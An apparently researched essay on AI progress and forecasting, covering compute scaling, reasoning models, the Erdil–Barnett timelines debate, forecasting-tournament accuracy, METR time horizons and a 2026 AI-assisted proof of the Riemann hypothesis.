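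AI models have gained some agency. In April 2025 Erdil said that AI could not even book a flight properly, though he expected it to do so by the end of the year. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was completing most of the tasks on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0. Besiroglu had proposed a harder test, in which a model would download a game released after its training data ended and play it to the end. He and Erdil cared about unfamiliar games because Anthropic's model Claude had got stuck in a cave for 48 hours while playing *Pokémon Red*, although Erdil thought it could probably have told a human player how to get out. A model can practise common kinds of computer task, so a high score on them does not show whether it can cope with a game it has never seen.

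Full multimodal understanding is the hardest to judge, because Besiroglu's only standard was that AI should have it "just like a human would". Models that operate a computer have some of this understanding, since they have to interpret what is on the screen.

It seems fair to count long software tasks as one unlock and leave the other two open. The largest training runs grew little in the meantime. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's Sevilla and Edelman estimated that xAI added less compute to turn Grok 3 into Grok 4 than it had used for Grok 3. That places Grok 3, probably the largest model in April 2025, between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used 1.9 to 3.8 times as much, an increase of 0.3 to 0.6 orders of magnitude.

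Several leading models used less compute than Grok 3. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A commenter noted that the largest, such as Mythos, may have used more. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a speculative figure of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, which would be only two to four times Grok 3's total.

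Companies' total use of compute grew faster than their largest runs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Besiroglu's rates give these chances of an unlock between April 2025 and December 2026:

| What sets the pace | Growth over the period | Expected unlocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 0.3–0.6 orders of magnitude | 0.1–0.2 | 9–18% |
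| Spending on compute by OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.8–1.0 orders of magnitude | 0.3 | 23–28% |
| The calendar, at one unlock every three to four years | 20 months | 0.4–0.6 | 33–43% |

An unlock in this period was about two to five times as likely at the calendar rate as at the rate based on training runs. This one event is modest evidence that AI was also improving for reasons other than larger training runs.

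### Reasoning models

Reasoning models illustrate some of those other reasons. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. To make a reasoning model, they then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and further training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. The model learns to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which uses more inference compute.

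Companies seldom publish figures that separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released its pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the industry should track this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

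| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | about 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code. A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to do this that puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

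GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. The difference must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining and from the extra computation o1 used to answer. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so pretraining helped too. But GPT-4.5 scored below o1, which came out earlier. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also predicted text almost equally well, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

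Epoch AI looked for the effect of reasoning models across the industry in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and also improved faster. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so the trend cannot show how much each contributed.

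Inference compute can change the results even when the model stays the same. Most tests of AI agents limit how much compute the agents can use. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the limit lets agents solve harder tasks and changes how fast the best systems appear to improve. A capability may therefore seem missing because the testers stopped the agent too early.

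Patel argued on his podcast that reasoning was easy to add, since developers had needed only about 1% more compute to do it. If so, agency might take just as little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only because of what developers had already built. In 2015 they would have needed tens of thousands of processors, trillions of words of training text, and a model cheap enough to run through long chains of reasoning. On this account, compute was necessary for reasoning models but not sufficient, since o1 also needed a new training method. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting the model use it.

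If we count new capabilities per order of magnitude of compute, we also attribute to compute the gains that came from better methods and data. The count will remain a good guide only if methods and data keep improving in step with compute, as they roughly did before 2025. If compute growth slows while methods and data keep improving at the same pace, each order of magnitude will bring more new capabilities than before.

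### Data, algorithms and scale

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much data and model design each contribute. They took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They then trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model design by a factor of 3.7.

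The two effects were mostly independent, so together they amount to a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Training compute for frontier language models grew about 5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute accounts for about 70% of the combined progress in pretraining, close to the two-thirds that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. But the experiment used tiny models and left out reinforcement learning. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse text.

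*My picture of the present in AI* attributes a much larger share of overall AI progress to algorithms, perhaps 60% to 80%. This is a rough judgment about a later period, when developers were gaining more from training after pretraining. Forecasters can't assume that either figure will hold for the next decade.

A deeper problem is that such shares depend on the order in which gains are counted, because many algorithms work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token. In this example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who adopts it and also moves from the smaller run to the larger one gets the equivalent of 4 × 10⁵ times the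 original compute. Someone who counts the design first, at the small scale, credits it with a factor of 1.1, while someone who counts it last, at the large scale, credits it with a factor of 4. Both calculations are correct, and there is no neutral way to divide the gain between algorithm and compute.

Patel and Han also note, in discussing their own results, that much research on model design makes it possible to use more compute, for instance by keeping very large runs stable. A test on small models cannot detect that benefit.

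Even so, a company's progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems that help with the research. The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment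 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### When scaling disappointed

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best-known disappointment. Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic and saw this as "a big disaster". Erdil had expected a better model that cost less to run. GPT-4.5 still improved on GPT-4o in both loss and benchmark scores. Scaling made it better at what language models already did but brought no new capability. OpenAI could get more improvement from reinforcement learning for less money.

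OpenAI's pretraining then made little progress for some time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning and other later training. Anyone tracking only pretraining would have missed one of Besiroglu's three unlocks.

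Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling by about 0.02 a year, but has been falling by about 0.16 a year since February 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If the faster trend continues, OpenAI's loss will fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months.

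Raschka notes that OpenAI's chart leaves out how much compute each model used, so it can't show whether a burst of compute produced the new mathematics. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that fixing the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. If this is right, the sudden improvement is weak evidence about the long-run pace of progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, similarly suggests that Mythos's abilities may reflect an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic cannot keep repeating.

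DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and became far better than any person. Erdil recalls that researchers then tried the same approach on mathematics and other subjects, where it did not work very well. However much compute AlphaZero used, it could not learn language or general knowledge from board games. AI became good at mathematics only after developers applied reinforcement learning to models that had already learned from huge amounts of text.

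Erdil and Besiroglu think today's language models may also look in hindsight like impressive systems that lacked something essential for agency. Patel doubts the comparison. He argues that researchers who wanted a reasoning model in 2015 had nothing to build on, whereas those who want an agent can start from a model with broad knowledge. Since he made that argument, progress on long software tasks has supported it, at least for work that a program can check.

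### How much further compute can grow

Sevilla and Edelman expected growth in the largest training runs to slow from 5-fold a year to between 2.5-fold and 3-fold. They saw little reason for companies to keep lengthening their runs, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods, and a long run delays the later work that makes a model useful. They noted that companies could keep up the old pace for a couple of years by giving whole data centres to a single run. Even with the slowdown, they thought a run of 10²⁹ FLOP was likely by 2030.

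That is about 100 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra used. If compute grows 5-fold a year, a developer would reach it in the second half of 2029. At 3-fold growth, a developer would reach it around the end of 2030, and at 2.5-fold, in late 2031.

Besiroglu's limit is higher, at three or four further orders of magnitude. Counted from Grok 4, that is between 5 × 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Training runs would reach it between 2030 and 2032 if compute grows 5-fold a year, and between 2033 and 2036 if it grows 2.5-fold. By then, on the compute-based count, AI would have gained one more unlock on average, or slightly more. After that, compute growth would depend mainly on cheaper chips and a larger world economy.

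### Why Erdil expects new capabilities and long timelines

Erdil thinks AI will gain many new abilities, but in April 2025 he did not expect it to automate all remote work until about 2045. He thinks that would require many more abilities than AI has now, and that compute will not grow fast enough to bring them all soon. He made this argument in an early 2025 debate with Barnett, whose timelines were among the shortest at Epoch AI.

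In that debate, Erdil and Barnett start from nearly the same count as Besiroglu. Barnett says that games, language and mathematics fell to AI within about ten years, so if only three or four such domains remain, they might take 10 to 15 years. Erdil replies that compute grew by nine orders of magnitude over that period, and he expects it to grow by only a little more than three by the end of the decade, which might bring one more domain. Barnett concedes that this is "a very good point".

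Erdil also doubts that the list of missing abilities is complete. People once thought AI would transform the economy if it could answer common-sense questions about what happens when someone moves an object. Models became good at this but turned out to lack other abilities that nobody had been paying attention to. One of his examples is a puzzle by Colin Fraser in which only one of 16 files contains a password. Under the puzzle's rules, if any file is empty, all the lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random. The puzzle is short, so a better memory for long tasks would not have helped.

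His probabilities are less pessimistic than his median date suggests. In the debate he gives AI about a 15% chance of matching the human brain by 2030, a little more than the 10% in his essay. He considers the next five years the most likely five-year period for this, because compute is growing fastest now. For example, if the chance were 15% in the first five years and 10% in each five-year period after that, the first period would be the most likely one, but the total would not reach 50% for more than 20 years.

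He reaches a similar date from revenue. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asks when the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA would reach that level. It would have to double a little over seven times. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings give these totals:

| What happens to the growth rate | Years for seven doublings |
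|---|---|
| Stays the same | 7 |
| Falls by 30% with each doubling | 26 |
| Halves with each doubling (revenue grows in a straight line) | 127 |

Erdil expects something like the middle row because young industries usually slow down as they grow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, had doubled at most twice more by 2025. He puts the chance of fully automating remote work within ten years at 30%. The weak point is the 30% slowdown, which he chose as a path between two extremes. A modest change in it moves the date by many years.

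Inference compute is his other constraint. He thinks AI workers will at first need at least as much computation as the people they replace. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, and by his estimate the world's human brains perform about 2,000 times as much. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match the brains' total around 2033. His argument therefore supports a date in the 2040s only if investment slows well before then.

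Barnett accepts most of the weaknesses that Erdil lists but expects developers to fix them sooner. He points to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In about a year, models went from doing little better than guessing on it to beating the graduate students hired for comparison. He also argues that AI's small economic effect so far is a poor guide to its future effect, because a worker needs several abilities at once and gaining the last one could make all the others valuable. And he asks why Erdil does not "update all the way" if his revisions nearly always shorten his timelines. Erdil answers that he has not revised them often enough to show a bias. His estimate for remote work had fallen from 40 years in 2023 to 30 in the debate, and it fell to about 20 within months, which strengthens Barnett's point.

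Erdil guessed that agency would probably not be the next domain AI mastered. The software agents of 2026 count against that guess, and they arrived after far less than three orders of magnitude of extra training compute. But his main claim is about all remote work, including jobs with vague goals and results that can't be checked automatically, so success at well-defined tasks leaves much of it unrefuted.

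Erdil and Barnett agree more closely about what was missing. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of records of AI systems making and carrying out plans would be enough to turn 2025's models into capable agents. Nobody had such records, and he did not know what they would cost to produce. Barnett proposed recording people at work until a model could do a little of each job, then using reinforcement learning for the rest, as developers had done with reasoning. How soon that works depends on how far skills learned in one job carry over to others, and on how quickly companies such as Mechanize can build realistic tasks for models to practise on.

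## How well did forecasters foresee what AI became able to do?

Since 2022, several groups have collected forecasts of what AI would be able to do by specific dates. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and 89 superforecasters, who had very accurate records in earlier geopolitical forecasting contests. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading one another.

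By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
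| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. They solved every problem except the hardest.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of about 65. But all four results came from rapid progress in language models, so a forecaster who missed that progress would probably have missed all of them. If the results are treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view by a factor of only two to four.

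Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy but still did not beat the trend rule. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation over judgment than it seems, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, and a trend rule does well on those.

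### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, a website called AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the coming year. The 421 people who answered were unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

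| Question | At the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Forecast rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
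| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so respondents who knew this could extrapolate from a large recent jump rather than forecast from near zero. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and two other leading models might have scored higher.

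The respondents' written reasons help explain the misses. Some thought Cybench was hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents pointed out that companies were training their models for it, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the midpoint. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is puzzled that the score stopped at about 81%.

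Revenue is the most interesting error because it had a clear trend. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but this explains only part of the gap. The three companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Even from that base, the two- or threefold annual growth that respondents often assumed would have given at most $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than these respondents expected even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else.

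Forecasters were less successful at judging danger and public opinion. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Respondents had doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but the share reached about 0.6%.

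### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR sums up the length of tasks a model can finish in its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR's researchers time people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, run the model on them, and fit a curve that can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so b is about 0.8. The curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour one.

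The horizon has risen quickly:

| Reported | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 h | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

Ajeya Cotra, who knew this measure well and now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case progress was speeding up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

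The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to survey more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked how long the 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos before the survey closed.

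Experts on the same panel expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours in about five and a half months, or by late October 2026. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take less than ten months.

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, their median forecast for the top score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, when the previous best models had each solved one. A score of 5 out of 15 is consistent with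 a true success rate between about 12% and 62%, so the experts' error may be smaller or larger than it looks.

Forecasters who extend the time horizon trend assume that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. This made going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extended the early trend without allowing for this overlooked a reason to expect a slowdown, but progress got faster from 30 minutes onwards.

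METR has since added longer, more open-ended tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who treated the time horizon as a measure of all office work would have missed this gap.

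### The Riemann hypothesis

In September 2025, Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030* listed autonomously proving a substantive new theorem as a task on which scaling had brought no visible progress. Fourteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

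ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers s for which the sum does not converge. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth estimate. The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

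Forecasts of when AI would solve such a problem varied widely:

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Early 2025 | DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem |
| Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI | 2025 | AI could feasibly solve the Riemann hypothesis within five years |
| LEAP's median expert | 2025 | 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 that AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps |
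| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | June 2026 | Median date of December 2035 for an AI system to solve one independently |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | 10% that another Millennium problem is solved by the end of the year |
| The mathematician Terence Tao | 2026 | A guess of 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

The entry for December 2035 comes from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which only 17 people had answered. They put a quarter of the probability on dates before 2030. On isinlor's (2020) Metaculus question, forecasters in November 2025 gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem.

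In 2026, AI advanced faster than most of these forecasts predicted. Williams (2026) describes the sequence in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May, an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours but drew on earlier human research. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

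Hassabis was therefore nearly right about the date, although another company did it first. Sevilla and Edelman were right about the division of labour. They thought mathematicians would most likely point an AI system in the right direction and it would do most of the work on a famous problem by the end of the decade. But they were describing AI trained with about 10²⁹ FLOP, about 100 times more than the largest known training runs so far. In this case the capability arrived with much less training compute than two optimistic forecasters had associated with it.

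Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the proof, contributed a good deal to it. Since his student days, he had been learning techniques that might help with the problem. He started from an argument by Stepanov that settles a similar question about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on how many times a function vanishes at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified version of the problem, and directed the work towards a setting where the same combination might succeed.

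Claude then went well beyond him. It proposed a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which supplies some of the missing multiplicity. For a sum over the whole numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links. Claude also did technical work in areas where Alpöge has little expertise, and he published the proof before he fully understood it. The main steps took about six weeks.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checking program also found no errors. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that Lean's community declared its "full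 confidence" in the proof. Understanding why the proof works is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and still relies on the computer proof for the central inequality.

Alpöge guided the proof, so it doesn't directly refute Epoch AI's statement about autonomous theorem-proving. A smaller result from August 2026 is a better test. Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to resolve it, but along the way proved something new about the zeros of the zeta function. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and used 60 copies of itself to check its approaches, while the people involved offered little more than encouragement. Less than a year earlier, Epoch AI had seen no progress on such tasks.

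The next step after the August result was also hard to predict. The mathematician James Maynard said at the time that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself. He may have been right about those approaches, since the November proof grew out of Stepanov's argument. But a reader who took his remark as a forecast about AI would have been wrong within three months.

People may also have been close to a proof without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, AI and a person solved the problem at about the same time, which would make this a remarkable capability but not one beyond human reach.

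LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. The question's 2027 deadline will therefore almost certainly resolve "no". The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 2% for that date because of this rule, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and he will score well. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. LEAP also requires that the AI's contribution "likely could not have been produced without the AI", and the judges could disagree about whether it meets this requirement because of Masullo's draft.

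### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Other forecasters expected too much. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid progress, in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities then surge. Readers compared its early figures with events in a discussion that tdo (2025) began in *tdko's Shortform*. In the scenario, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best actual score was about 75% that month and still only 80.9% at the end of the year. One of the scenario's curves also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but the horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP opened its survey in April 2026.

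Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen "reasonably compelling arguments" for very fast progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he wrote that such progress might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, meaning that AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take people eight hours. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and around 210 before that, so progress had sped up, but by much less than those arguments suggested. AI passed eight hours early in 2026, about six months later than they implied.

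The same scenario can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. *AI 2027* also forecast how much AI would speed up AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026) then judged, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that events were several months ahead of the scenario.

Company leaders have made bolder predictions. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The claim is hard to score because he proposed no test, but it seems false if intelligence includes the ordinary skills of a competent employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.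 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That prediction has another year to run, but judging by results like Hong's, a lot would have to change for it to come true.

So far, the most optimistic forecasters have been wrong by months and the cautious ones by years. This comparison is unfair to the cautious, because optimists usually made predictions for the near future. Something forecast for 2035 may already have happened, which would make that forecast nine years too late, but it is too soon to know whether a forecast for 2025 was ten years too early. If AI doesn't reach Amodei's standard until the 2040s, his forecast will have been wrong by more than a decade.

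### Are the errors larger when there is no trend?

Erdil's argument implies that forecasters should do worst on tasks that AI cannot yet do. To check this, we can group eleven of the forecasts by whether models already had meaningful scores. We count a forecast as a large miss if superforecasters gave the outcome a probability of 10% or less, or if the median forecast predicted less than 60% of the actual rise.

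| When people made the forecast | Large miss | No large miss |
|---|---|---|
| Models already had meaningful scores | MATH, MMLU, Cybench | QuALITY, RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld |
| AI scored near zero or had never succeeded | Olympiad gold, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), Millennium problem | FrontierMath |

Forecasters made large misses on three of the four tasks without a trend and three of the seven with one. The difference is in the direction Erdil expects, but it is weak evidence. If a trend made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time. The result also depends on the cut-off for a large miss. Cybench exceeds it by only three percentage points, and counting Cybench as a smaller miss lowers the 35% figure to 20%.

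A convincing test would need many more tasks. If forecasters badly misjudged 30% of tasks with a trend and 70% of tasks without one, researchers would need about 20 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks would also have to be independent, and these are not, because reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming together. Several of the misses may therefore have the same cause.

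Following one task over time avoids some of these problems. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. By early July 2025, when models had been improving at mathematics for some time, forecasters expected a publicly available language model to reach gold around January 2026, according to Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). AI systems that were not yet public reached the gold standard later that month. The later forecast was much closer, but having a trend to follow may not explain all of the improvement, since an event a few months away is easier to date than one three years away.

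The record also mostly covers work where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, which are of this kind, as are almost all the tasks that people forecast too cautiously. If panels had been asked in 2022 when AI would design a useful test of AI or do a research assistant's whole job, some might have been too optimistic.

Forecasters with no trend to extend can also expect too much, as they did with carbon capture. Machines were removing hardly any carbon dioxide from the air in 2022, and both groups in the tournament overestimated the amount removed in 2024 by a factor of more than 30. The lack of a trend is therefore a good reason to allow for a wider range of outcomes, but not in itself a reason to expect faster progress.

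The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Forecasters' accuracy on the questions settled so far barely correlated with their views of long-term risk, so the experts' better record on AI benchmarks is only a weak reason to prefer their answer.

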